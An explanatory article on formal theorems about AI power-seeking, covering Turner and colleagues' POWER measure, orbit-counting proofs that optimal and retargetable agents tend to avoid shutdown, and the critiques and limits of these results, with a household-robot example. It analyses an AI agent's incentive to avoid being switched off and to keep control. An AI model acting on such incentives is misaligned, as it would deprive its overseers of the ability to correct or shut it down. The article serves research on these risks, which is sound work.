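# How formal results on AI power-seeking depend on optimal choice and on what the agent knows

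## Markov decision processes, optimal policies and the definition of power

In AI safety research, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over what happens next, for example by acquiring money or computing resources or by preventing one's own shutdown. Some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to behave this way whatever task their designers set, because control over the future helps with nearly any task. Others reply that this expectation projects human ambitions onto machines. Mathematical work now bears on the dispute. Its first theorems describe agents (anything that chooses actions) that always choose as well as possible in an environment they know completely. Trained systems are rarely like that, so what the theorems imply for them depends on where the proofs use those two assumptions and on what still holds without them.

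Before the formal results, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued informally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and people do things that serve many of their goals, such as filing a tax return on time, without having a drive to do them.

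In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner (2022) states a stronger version of the thesis, that most objectives are best served by gaining power and resources. Saying "most" rather than "a wide range" requires some way of counting objectives, and the claim also requires a definition of power.

### A decision problem with an off state

The theorems use a standard model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process. A finite one has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every combination of state and action. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state can stand in for the whole past, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

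For example, suppose a household robot has four states: Dock, Kitchen, Workshop and Off. From Dock, it can switch itself off, which leads to Off, or leave, which leads to Kitchen. From Kitchen it can stay put or go to Workshop, and from Workshop it can stay put or go back. Off is a terminal state, which means that every action taken there leads back to it. Each action in this example has a certain outcome, but a Markov decision process also allows an action to lead to different states with different probabilities.

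A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects each time step it spends there. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) leave the reward function out of the description of the environment so that they can vary the rewards while keeping the environment fixed. The shutdown state, Off, gets a number like any other state, and an agent that ends up there goes on collecting it forever. Some reward functions therefore make Off the best state to be in, and any claim about what most reward functions favour has to count them.

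A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its score is the sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, with each reward multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about a tenth of one per cent at γ = 0.5. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. This imagined state is different from Off, which is on the map and has its own reward.

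Suppose the rewards are 0.5 at the Dock, 0.7 in Off, 0.4 in the Kitchen and 0.9 in the Workshop. With γ = 0.9, a robot that switches itself off at once gets a discounted total of 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8. A robot that crosses the Kitchen and settles in the Workshop gets 0.5 + 0.36 + 7.29 = 8.15. No policy does better from the Dock, so 8.15 is the Dock's optimal value, written V*, and going to the Kitchen is the optimal action. With γ = 0.5, switching off gives the higher total, 1.20 against 1.15 for the Workshop. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.6.

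An optimal policy attains the highest possible value at every state. A finite problem with γ below 1 always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The definition uses the true transition probabilities and the reward function, but it doesn't specify how to find the policy or what the agent would have to know.

### The POWER of a state

Turner and colleagues start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If a reward function stands for a goal, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there can achieve that goal. Averaging over many reward functions then gives something like ability in general. Their measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

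POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward at that state, and E is the average over reward functions R from some chosen distribution, with V* computed separately for each R. R(s) is subtracted because the agent receives it just for starting in s, which it doesn't control. Discounted totals grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average per step. Dividing by γ corrects for the one-step delay before the first remaining reward.

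In the standard example, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once in Off, the agent can only stay there, so its optimal value is R(Off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial R(Off) leaves γR(Off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition gives R(Off). The average of R(Off) is 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2 at every discount rate.

In the Kitchen the agent can settle from the next step onward in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward. The same cancellation leaves the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both fall below x is x², which makes the average of the larger one 2/3. That is the POWER of the Kitchen, and of the Workshop too, again whatever γ is. (With n rooms to choose from, the figure would be n/(n + 1).)

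The Dock's POWER depends on γ because the Workshop is two steps away. It rises from 2/3 when γ is near 0, where only the immediate choice between Off and the Kitchen matters, to 3/4 when γ is near 1, where the agent is in effect choosing which of three places to stay in forever.

| State | Possible next states | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1/2 |
| Kitchen | Kitchen, Workshop | 2/3 |
| Workshop | Workshop, Kitchen | 2/3 |
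| Dock | Off, Kitchen | between 2/3 and 3/4, rising with γ |

A state's POWER depends on where the agent can stay as well as where it can go. Turner and colleagues work through a case equivalent to letting the robot visit the Workshop but making it leave after one step. The Kitchen's POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because even an agent that gets far more reward in the Workshop can spend only every other step there.

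An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. Leaving the Dock is therefore power-seeking compared with switching off, because it leads to a POWER of 2/3 rather than 1/2. Since the definition compares actions with each other, an action can be power-seeking even if it lowers the agent's POWER. For a robot with γ near 1, leaving the Dock lowers POWER from 3/4 to 2/3, because Off is no longer among its options, but switching off lowers it further. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is small when γ is near 1, so large changes in POWER come from steps that the agent cannot quickly undo. Entering a terminal state is the extreme case.

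None of this shows that optimal policies take power-seeking actions. With the rewards in the earlier example and γ = 0.5, the optimal policy shuts the robot down.

### Whose uncertainty the average represents

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the distribution of reward functions. In a question session after a short talk by Turner (TurnTrout in the transcript), a participant called habryka objected that the supposed incentive to seek power disappears if one averages only over strange reward functions that favour being unable to do anything. Turner answered that in a finite environment one can treat all states alike, for instance with independent and identically distributed rewards, and so assume nothing about which goals are reasonable. That is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing about the agent, but it's less convincing for a system whose designers chose its reward with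 some care. The published theorems rest on a weaker device, which compares each reward function with its own permutations.

In the formula, the agent always knows its reward function. One finds the best policy for each reward function and only then takes the average. The average reflects the uncertainty of an observer who has to predict the agent without knowing its goal, though it can be misread as describing an agent that keeps its options open because it doesn't yet know what it will want. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sets up his discussion of instrumental convergence in the same way, with a superintelligent agent named Sia about whose intrinsic desires "we know nothing at all".

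Reversing the order of the two operations changes the result. Suppose the robot did not know its reward function, would never learn more about it, and had to commit to one policy. Every state would then have an expected reward of 1/2, every policy would do equally well, and the Kitchen would be worth no more than Off. An agent that expects to learn its goal later does have a reason to keep its options open, but that argument has different premises, and POWER does not represent it.

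### What an imperfect agent may lack

Suppose the robot at the Dock switches itself off, even though leaving is optimal with γ = 0.9 and the original rewards.

The robot may have a perfect map but search too shallowly. It compares only the rewards one step ahead, 0.7 in Off and 0.4 in the Kitchen, so it chooses Off. Such limits are common, and Turner and colleagues point out that in complex environments even policies that outperform humans are seldom optimal. Or the robot may search perfectly but use a map that wrongly shows the door from the Kitchen to the Workshop as locked. Or the map may leave out the Workshop, so the robot's calculation doesn't include it at all. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in all three cases, but more computation would fix only the first.

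*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies decision makers whose model of the environment is incomplete rather than wrong. The traditional model assumes that the decision maker knows all the states and actions. Established learning methods relax this assumption only in part. For example, RMAX, the algorithm the paper builds on, starts with a full list of actions and learns by trial what each one does. In the paper's own model, the decision maker can take only the actions it is aware of, and it finds new ones through a special "explore" action. The paper gives the example of a new video game player who thinks the arrow keys are the only controls, when the game also responds to eye movements. Such a player will just choose among the arrow keys if they have no idea that anything is missing, but suspecting that other controls exist would give them a reason to look.

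Whether an agent is unaware of an option or mistaken about a known one depends partly on how we describe its actions. A chess player knows every legal move, so a missed win looks like a failure of search, yet Halpern and colleagues treat thinking in chess as a form of exploration. A mathematician could in principle write any proof in English, so every proof is among her possible actions in that sense, but she is unaware of most proofs if we describe her actions in terms of the techniques she has in mind. The distinction is still useful because being unaware of an option and being mistaken about a known one can change the incentive to seek power in different ways.

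### Incentives in the environment and in the agent's world model

All the POWER figures above are calculated from the true map, but a robot plans using its own world model. If it wrongly believes the Workshop door is locked, then in its model the Kitchen is a dead end like Off, with a POWER of 1/2. The environment still contains an incentive to leave the Dock, in the sense that leaving would serve more goals, but the robot would not find it through its own calculations. Conversely, if the model includes a room that doesn't exist, the robot may work to keep access to it.

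The gap can be very wide. TurnTrout asks the audience to imagine facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Average optimal value would probably still rate the victim as powerful, because some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate everyone watching, and an optimal policy would begin with those twitches. No human could find them. His preferred remedy is to ask how well this particular agent, with its own way of turning goals into plans, could achieve many goals from where it stands, and he concedes that he has no clean way to say which plans an agent could find. (Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for bounded agents along these lines.)

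Rob Miles, another participant, asked whether an agent that is locked in a box but has a good plan for getting out already has the power that lies outside. It does if power is measured by optimal value. Turner replied that an agent with consistent beliefs should not expect its power to rise on average, but it will see itself gaining power when something surprises it, such as someone opening a box it had thought too hard to escape. An agent's estimate of its own power can therefore jump even when the environment's possibilities do not change.

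Bostrom's thesis also moves from what would help an agent reach its goal, which is a fact about the environment, to a prediction about what agents will pursue. This step depends on the agent's intelligence, as Bostrom acknowledges. He writes that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has, and he therefore concentrates on hypothetical superintelligences. Turner and colleagues make the idealisation exact by studying optimal policies. An optimal policy takes advantage of whatever the actual environment allows, whether or not any real agent could have discovered it, so their proofs need no account of what the agent knows.

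## How the theorems about optimal policies are proved and what they assume

Suppose an agent must choose between dying and surviving, and if it survives it can have either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so surviving is the best choice in four of the six. Any three different numbers would give the same count. Surviving is best more often because it can lead to two outcomes, while dying leads to only one.

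At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues presented a general version of this count as the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies. The general version has to account for delays, chance events and actions whose consequences overlap.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The household robot at the Dock faces nearly the same choice, with Off replacing death and the Kitchen and the Workshop replacing the fruits. Its reward function so far has given 0.5 to the Dock, 0.7 to Off, 0.4 to the Kitchen and 0.9 to the Workshop. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, and the resulting 24 reward functions form the orbit of the original one. In symbols, the orbit of R is the set of all φ·R, where φ is a permutation of the states and φ·R gives the state φ(s) the reward that R gave to s.

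For each of the 24 reward functions, we can work out whether the robot does better by leaving the Dock or switching itself off. The number for which leaving is better depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate γ | Leaving is better | Switching off is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing the members of each orbit. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. An even split therefore counts as "most". Each of their results has an extra condition under which the reverse inequality fails, but a particular orbit can still split evenly, as in the first row of the table. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the extra condition guarantees a strict inequality whenever the states'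 rewards are independent draws from one continuous, bounded distribution.

Orbits are also defined for probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case in which one function has all the probability, so the results don't require anyone to be unsure of the agent's goal.

### Options as lists of visits

To compare actions with delayed consequences, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. This list is the policy's visit distribution, f. With γ = 0.5, a robot that switches itself off at once has 1 visit to the Dock and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 visit to Off. A robot that settles in the Workshop has 1 visit to the Dock, 0.5 to the Kitchen and 0.5 to the Workshop. Multiplying visits by rewards and adding up gives the value of the policy, so

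V*(s, γ) = the maximum of f · r over all f in F(s)

where r is the list of rewards and F(s) is the set of visit distributions of all policies that start in s. The rewards have no influence on F(s), which depends only on the transitions. Some of its members never matter. A robot that shuttles forever between the Kitchen and the Workshop, for example, never does better than both of the robots that settle in one room. F_nd(s) contains only the visit distributions that are uniquely best for some reward function and discount rate.

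A set A of visit distributions contains a copy of a set B if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of B into a member of A. For example, swapping Off with the Kitchen turns "Off forever" into "the Kitchen forever", which is one of the robot's options after leaving the Dock. No swap works in the other direction, because the robot has several options after leaving and only one after switching off.

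Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

The Kitchen and Off meet this condition. Some reward distributions give Off more POWER than the Kitchen, but in every orbit at least as many give the Kitchen more POWER than Off.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that are both available in s. The visit distributions that begin with a must contain a copy of those that begin with a′. If the agent also cannot return to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions. For optimality the side condition is different: the agent must be unable to reach the states beyond a and a′ except by taking one of these two actions in s (or an action with identical effects). Then

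P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ)

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal in s. Leaving the Dock and switching off satisfy both side conditions.

A copy in this sense has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have such exact symmetries. Theorem 6.13 ignores timing. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. All that matters then is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. RSD(s) is the set of long-run shares that the agent can bring about from s ("RSD" stands for recurrent state distribution). Let D and D′ be two parts of this set. If D contains a copy of D′, and if the agent's other useful long-run options share no states with D or D′, then

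P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average).

In words, it is average-optimal to end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x where the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x, average)

and if there is a third, the reverse inequality fails. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so for a terminal x, ending up elsewhere means never entering it. This is how the authors arrive at shutdown. Their example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual rules and an arbitrary reward function. Running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to die at once, though most of them look nothing like the game's own score. The corollary is weaker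 for states that an agent can leave. An average-optimal robot will tend not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, but it may well pass through.

The theorems guarantee only a modest majority, because "most" means at least half of the permutations. If the agent can choose among n places to settle, all with different rewards, each place is best in only 1/n of the permutations. Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments have stronger incentives, but they leave open whether a million suitable swaps imply a stronger tendency than one.

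### The proof in four steps

Let A be the set of visit distributions that begin with a′, let B be the set that begin with a, and let φ be the swap that copies A into B. Let V_A(R) be the highest value in A under the reward function R.

1. V_A(R) ≤ V_B(φ·R). If rewards move along with the states, totals stay the same, so the best member of A has a counterpart in B that earns just as much under φ·R. B may also contain something better.
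2. V_A(φ·R) ≤ V_B(R). This is step 1 with φ·R in the place of R, because swapping twice restores the original.
3. Suppose that R makes a′ strictly better, so that V_B(R) < V_A(R). Then V_A(φ·R) ≤ V_B(R) < V_A(R) ≤ V_B(φ·R), and so φ·R makes a strictly better.
4. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Every member of the orbit that favours a′ therefore has its own partner that favours a, and the members that favour a are at least as numerous.

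If we ignore the reward at the Dock, then with the robot's original rewards and γ = 0.5, switching off is worth 0.7 and leaving is worth 0.65. Swapping the rewards of Off and the Kitchen makes switching off worth 0.4 and leaving worth 0.8. The chain in step 3 is then 0.4 ≤ 0.65 < 0.7 ≤ 0.8.

If the agent has further actions, action a must also do at least as well as those to be optimal. The swap must then leave the remaining options unchanged, so Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 restrict how the sets may overlap. The proof for POWER has the same four steps but uses averages over a distribution of reward functions instead of single values.

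### Where the proof uses perfect choice and full knowledge

The assumptions about what the agent believes and how it chooses are in the definitions of V_A, A and B, not in the four steps. Dropping some of them breaks a step of the proof, while dropping others leaves the mathematics valid but changes what it describes.

V_A(R) is a maximum over policies. Step 1 relies on this, and so does the inference from "a is better" to "the agent takes a". With γ = 0.9, leaving is optimal for 16 of the 24 reward functions, but a robot that switches itself off whatever its rewards are would do so in all 24 cases. If an agent doesn't optimise, we need some other reason to think that swapping the rewards would change its choice (a property called retargetability in Turner's later work).

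The sets A and B come from the true transition probabilities. If the robot plans with its own map, the same proof works on the sets that the map implies, but the conclusion is about what looks best to the robot. A robot that wrongly believes the Workshop door is locked sees one place to stay after switching off and one place to stay after leaving. For this robot the orbit splits 12 to 12 at every discount rate, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

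A and B also include every policy the environment allows, even ones the agent has never thought of. Suppose the robot has two shutdown modes, which count as separate states with separate rewards, and knows about both but has never discovered the Workshop. Of the three places it knows, the Kitchen is the best in only a third of the permutations, so a long-sighted robot will usually shut down. On the full map there are two places on each side and the count is even. (Whether two shutdown modes are one state or two is a choice about how to describe the environment, and the counts depend on it.)

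A policy in this model assigns an action to each state, which assumes that the agent can tell the states apart. Suppose the robot has no memory and can't distinguish the Kitchen from the Workshop, so it must do the same thing in both. It can stay in the Kitchen or shuttle back and forth, but it can't settle in the Workshop, because that requires moving in one room and staying put in the other. By long-run average reward, leaving is then better for 14 of the 24 reward functions and switching off is better for 9, with one tie. For a robot that knows which room it is in, the counts are 16 and 8. Leaving is still better for most reward functions in this case because staying in the Kitchen is still a copy of staying in Off. In other environments, the policies the agent can't carry out might include the copy itself, and then step 1 fails.

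The theorems also assume that planning doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If it did, the reduction would probably be larger for the action that leaves more to work out, and an option and its relabelled copy would then no longer have the same value. Suppose planning takes away 0.25 of the robot's reward at every step for as long as it is running. In the long run, switching off is then better for 14 of the 24 reward functions, and leaving is better for the other 10.

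### More POWER with less chance of being optimal

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. The agent can go north or north-east, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1. Going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3.

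One map that produces these figures has a hall, a lobby, a corridor and two rooms. From the hall the agent can enter the lobby (north) or the corridor (north-east). It can stay in the lobby forever or go on to the corridor, and from the corridor it must enter one of the two rooms and remain there. The agent can therefore settle in any of three places from the lobby and either of two from the corridor, which gives the figures of 3/4 and 2/3. But with γ near 1, the lobby is worth entering only if it is the best of the three places, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, going through the lobby only delays the agent's arrival at a better room.

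Turner and colleagues say the difference arises because POWER is a mean, whereas the probability of being optimal is more like a median. The example doesn't contradict their theorems, because both rooms can be reached after either action, so the two actions lack the separation that the results about optimality require.

### Reversible actions, vases and random ghosts

The sharpest criticism of the paper came from people who built more environments of this kind. In one of them, a car drives down a one-way street with five places in a row. It can wait at any place for any length of time or drive on to the next, but it can't go back, and the last place amounts to shutdown. Waiting at the first place keeps all five places reachable, so it is the POWER-seeking action. But when γ is near 1, waiting there forever is optimal only if the first place has the highest reward of the five. Driving on is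 therefore optimal for four fifths of reward functions at the first place, three quarters at the second and two thirds at the third. The critics asked which condition excluded this environment from the paper's main claim.

Turner answered that the missing condition is disjointness. A car that waits can still drive on later, so the outcomes of driving on are also outcomes of waiting, and Theorem 6.13 can't be used to compare the two actions, though it can be used to compare whole journeys. Only one reward function in five makes the last place the best place to stop, so an optimal car usually drives on and usually stops before the end. He accepted that seeking power and acting optimally differ in this example and that the paper needed to explain this better.

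The published paper has a rule of thumb for such cases. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be both average-optimal and POWER-seeking. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown meets the non-overlap condition automatically, since a terminal state leads nowhere else. The reply therefore preserves the result about shutdown, but it leaves the paper's title broader than what the theorems establish, because an optimal policy may give up POWER whenever keeping it would only delay something better.

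A second dispute was about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. A critic objected that many reward functions give the same reward whether or not the vase is broken, and that for every one that gives more reward for an intact vase, another gives more for a broken one, with the two rewards swapped. Turner replied that the claim is only about breaking the vase immediately, since the robot can still break it later but can't undo the damage. The two points are compatible, because Proposition 6.9 guarantees at least an even split, and the critic's pairing suggests that the majority may not be much larger.

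Randomness causes a different problem. If a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, the player can't be sure of ending up in any single state except by dying at once, because the ghost's position is part of the state. Corollary 6.14 needs at least two such states. Most reward functions plausibly still favour staying alive in this version, but the corollary doesn't prove it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the similarity condition hard to meet, and they leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work. This matters in practice because few environments outside games and simulations have exact symmetries.

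### Limits that the authors state

Counting permutations gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that some members may be much more likely than others to end up in a real system, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't measure how hard it is, because they count the reward functions that favour shutdown regardless of whether a designer would ever write one.

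The results for γ = 1 only partly extend to discount rates just below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. But *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* has no result that extends Theorem 6.13 from average-optimal policies to policies that are optimal at a rate slightly below 1. Its claim that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. The paper notes that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

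The most important caveats for AI systems are that most real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They still expect the main conclusions to generalise, and they point out that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. That expectation needs an argument about what training produces, which the theorems do not provide, and Turner later came to doubt this step.

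## Agents that do not choose the best policy

The proof about optimal policies pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with another that favours staying on. This pairing works if the agent's choice changes when the rewards change, as it does for many agents that don't maximise anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2022) uses the same pairing without assuming optimality.

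The function p(X | θ) gives the probability that an agent brings about some outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter is usually a reward function, but it can be anything someone could set differently. In one example, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if θ is 1 and survives otherwise. A is the smaller set of outcomes, such as shutdown alone, and B is the larger set, such as everything the agent could reach by staying on.

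### Retargetability and the n-to-1 count

Definition 3.3 covers the simplest case. The function p is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

A single swap therefore turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. By the same argument as in the proof about optimal policies, at least as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

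Turner and colleagues had left open whether a million suitable swaps imply a stronger tendency than one. Definition 3.5 deals with this by asking for n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, which may differ from one orbit to another. They must meet three conditions for every θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
3. If i and j are different, φᵢ·θ is never the same as φⱼ·θ′, where θ′ is any setting in the orbit that favours A.

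By Theorem 3.6, if p meets these conditions, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. To see why, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k different members that favour B. Condition 3 ensures that these groups don't overlap, so at least nk members favour B.

Without condition 3 the theorem would be false. Suppose the household robot can end up in Off, the Kitchen or the Workshop, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It picks Off if the rewards for Off, the Kitchen and the Workshop are 1-3-2, 2-1-3 or 3-2-1, and picks one of the rooms otherwise. Swapping Off's reward with the Kitchen's turns each of these three settings into one where the robot picks a room. Swapping Off's reward with the Workshop's produces the same three room settings. The robot therefore picks Off in three settings and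 a room in three, even though both swaps always turn a setting where it picks Off into one where it picks a room. Turner and Tadepalli give a rule of this kind as a counterexample.

Condition 2 allows the analysis to leave out reward functions that nobody would use. If designers only write reward functions under which Off is best, every swap that would change the robot's choice produces a reward function outside Θ, and the theorem doesn't apply. This partly answers the objection that the earlier results give every permutation equal weight, though someone still has to know which reward functions belong in Θ.

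### Which choice rules pass

Theorem A.13, a more general result, removes the need to check these conditions for each rule. It covers every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, not on their names. If B contains n separate copies of A, and the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged, any such rule favours B over A by at least n to 1.

The argument resembles the one for optimal policies, with probabilities of choice in place of highest values. Let Bᵢ be the copy of A that the swap φᵢ produces, and suppose that θ favours A. Then

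p(A | φᵢ·θ) = p(Bᵢ | θ) ≤ p(B | θ) < p(A | θ) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·θ) ≤ p(B | φᵢ·θ).

The equalities hold because moving the rewards along with the outcomes makes no difference to a rule that ignores the outcomes' names. The "≤" signs hold because an agent is at least as likely to end up somewhere in B as in one part of B. The chain holds even if the agent does not prefer more reward to less.

The table shows the results of applying several rules to the choice between death, a cherry and an apple, for each of the six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

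| Choice rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Noisy chooser (temperature 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random chooser of outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last rule fails, because changing the utilities never changes its choice. The minimiser passes because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, so the original argument applies directly. The random chooser gives each outcome a one-in-three chance whatever the utilities are, so survival is always twice as likely as death.

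The noisy chooser is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks an outcome with utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 1 it picks the best outcome 99.3 per cent of the time, so its row matches the maximiser's. At temperatures above about 10.4, it picks death less than half the time even when death has utility 10, so survival is likelier than death in all six orders. By this count of orders, adding noise strengthens the agent's tendency to survive because it moves the agent closer to choosing at random.

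A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach some threshold. Setting a modest target looks like a natural way to make an agent less grasping, so its result matters more for design than the minimiser's. With a threshold of 3, utilities of 10 and 5 are both good enough. In four of the six orders death is one of the two acceptable outcomes, and the agent tosses a coin between death and a fruit. In the other two orders both fruits are acceptable and death isn't. The rule passes, since survival is strictly favoured twice and death never. (The caption to the paper's own table gives the share of strict cases as two thirds for all four rules shown there, but the satisficer's figures in that table give one third.)

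The satisficer passes only weakly. If it were even slightly more likely to choose death when both outcomes were acceptable, death would be more likely in four orders and survival in two. For example, an agent that checks its options in turn and takes the first acceptable one will die in those four orders if death comes first on its list. Theorem A.13 doesn't cover this agent, because its choice depends on the options' positions on the list as well as on their utilities. The result about satisficers therefore depends on their choosing with equal probability among acceptable outcomes, and a real agent with limited time might well prefer the closest one.

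A low target doesn't make a satisficer more willing to be switched off. If it chooses evenly among acceptable outcomes, having many options makes shutdown much less likely. Suppose shutdown is acceptable and there are nine alternatives, each with an even chance of being acceptable. The satisficer then shuts down only about a fifth of the time, because it usually has several other acceptable outcomes to choose from.

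Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options, when all options start out equally likely. They conjecture that it also holds for unequal starting probabilities if each outcome in B starts out at least as likely as each outcome in A. A designer who wants a cautious quantilizer would try to violate this condition by giving drastic plans a very low starting probability.

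### A learner that has to find out its rewards

All the rules in the table assume known utilities. The paper also includes a learner that discovers them by trial, in a setup called a bandit problem. The learner has five actions, each with a fixed reward that it sees only after taking that action. It usually repeats whichever action has looked best so far, but occasionally tries another at random. After 100 trials, it commits to the action with the highest estimated reward.

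Here A contains the first action, B contains the other four, and p describes the whole training procedure, from the input rewards to the resulting action. If the first action has the highest reward, the learner will probably settle on it. If we swap its reward with that of any other action, the learner will probably settle on that action instead. There are four such swaps, so most reward functions lead to an action in B, by a ratio of at least 4 to 1.

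The proof works only if the learner explores enough. The paper's lower bound on the chance of learning the best action is 1 − (1 − e/4)¹⁰⁰, where e is the share of trials on which the learner explores. Turner and Tadepalli treat this bound as close to 1, which is reasonable at e = 0.1, where it is 92 per cent, but not at e = 0.01, where it is only 22 per cent. A learner that explores too little may keep the first action it tried, and then changing the rewards of the other actions does not affect its choice.

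### Policies within ε of the best

An agent can also fall short of optimality by a limited amount. A policy is near-optimal if its average reward per step is within ε of the best available. In the long run, the household robot can get 0.9 per step in the Workshop or 0.7 in Off. With ε = 0.1, a near-optimal robot must go to the Workshop, but with ε = 0.25 it may switch itself off instead.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose there is one shutdown outcome and n others, the agent can settle in any of them forever, and all n + 1 rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let x be the reward of shutdown and M the highest reward among the others. A deterministic policy ends up in a single outcome, so it can end in shutdown and still get within ε of the best available reward only if x ≥ M − ε.

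For a given M above ε, the chance that x is less than M − ε is M − ε itself, since x is uniform. If M is below ε, the chance is zero. The share of reward functions for which the policy must avoid shutdown is therefore the average of M − ε, counting negative values as zero. We can calculate that average by adding up the probability that M exceeds t, for all t from ε to 1. M is below t only if all n rewards are, so this probability is 1 − tⁿ, and

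share = ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − tⁿ) dt = (1 − ε) − (1 − εⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

At ε = 0 this equals n/(n + 1), the share for an optimal policy, and at ε = 1 it is zero, because every policy is then good enough. By similar reasoning, the policy must choose shutdown if x is greater than M + ε, which happens for a share (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) of reward functions. For the remaining reward functions, the policy may either choose shutdown or avoid it.

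| Other outcomes (n) | ε | Must avoid shutdown | May do either | Must shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
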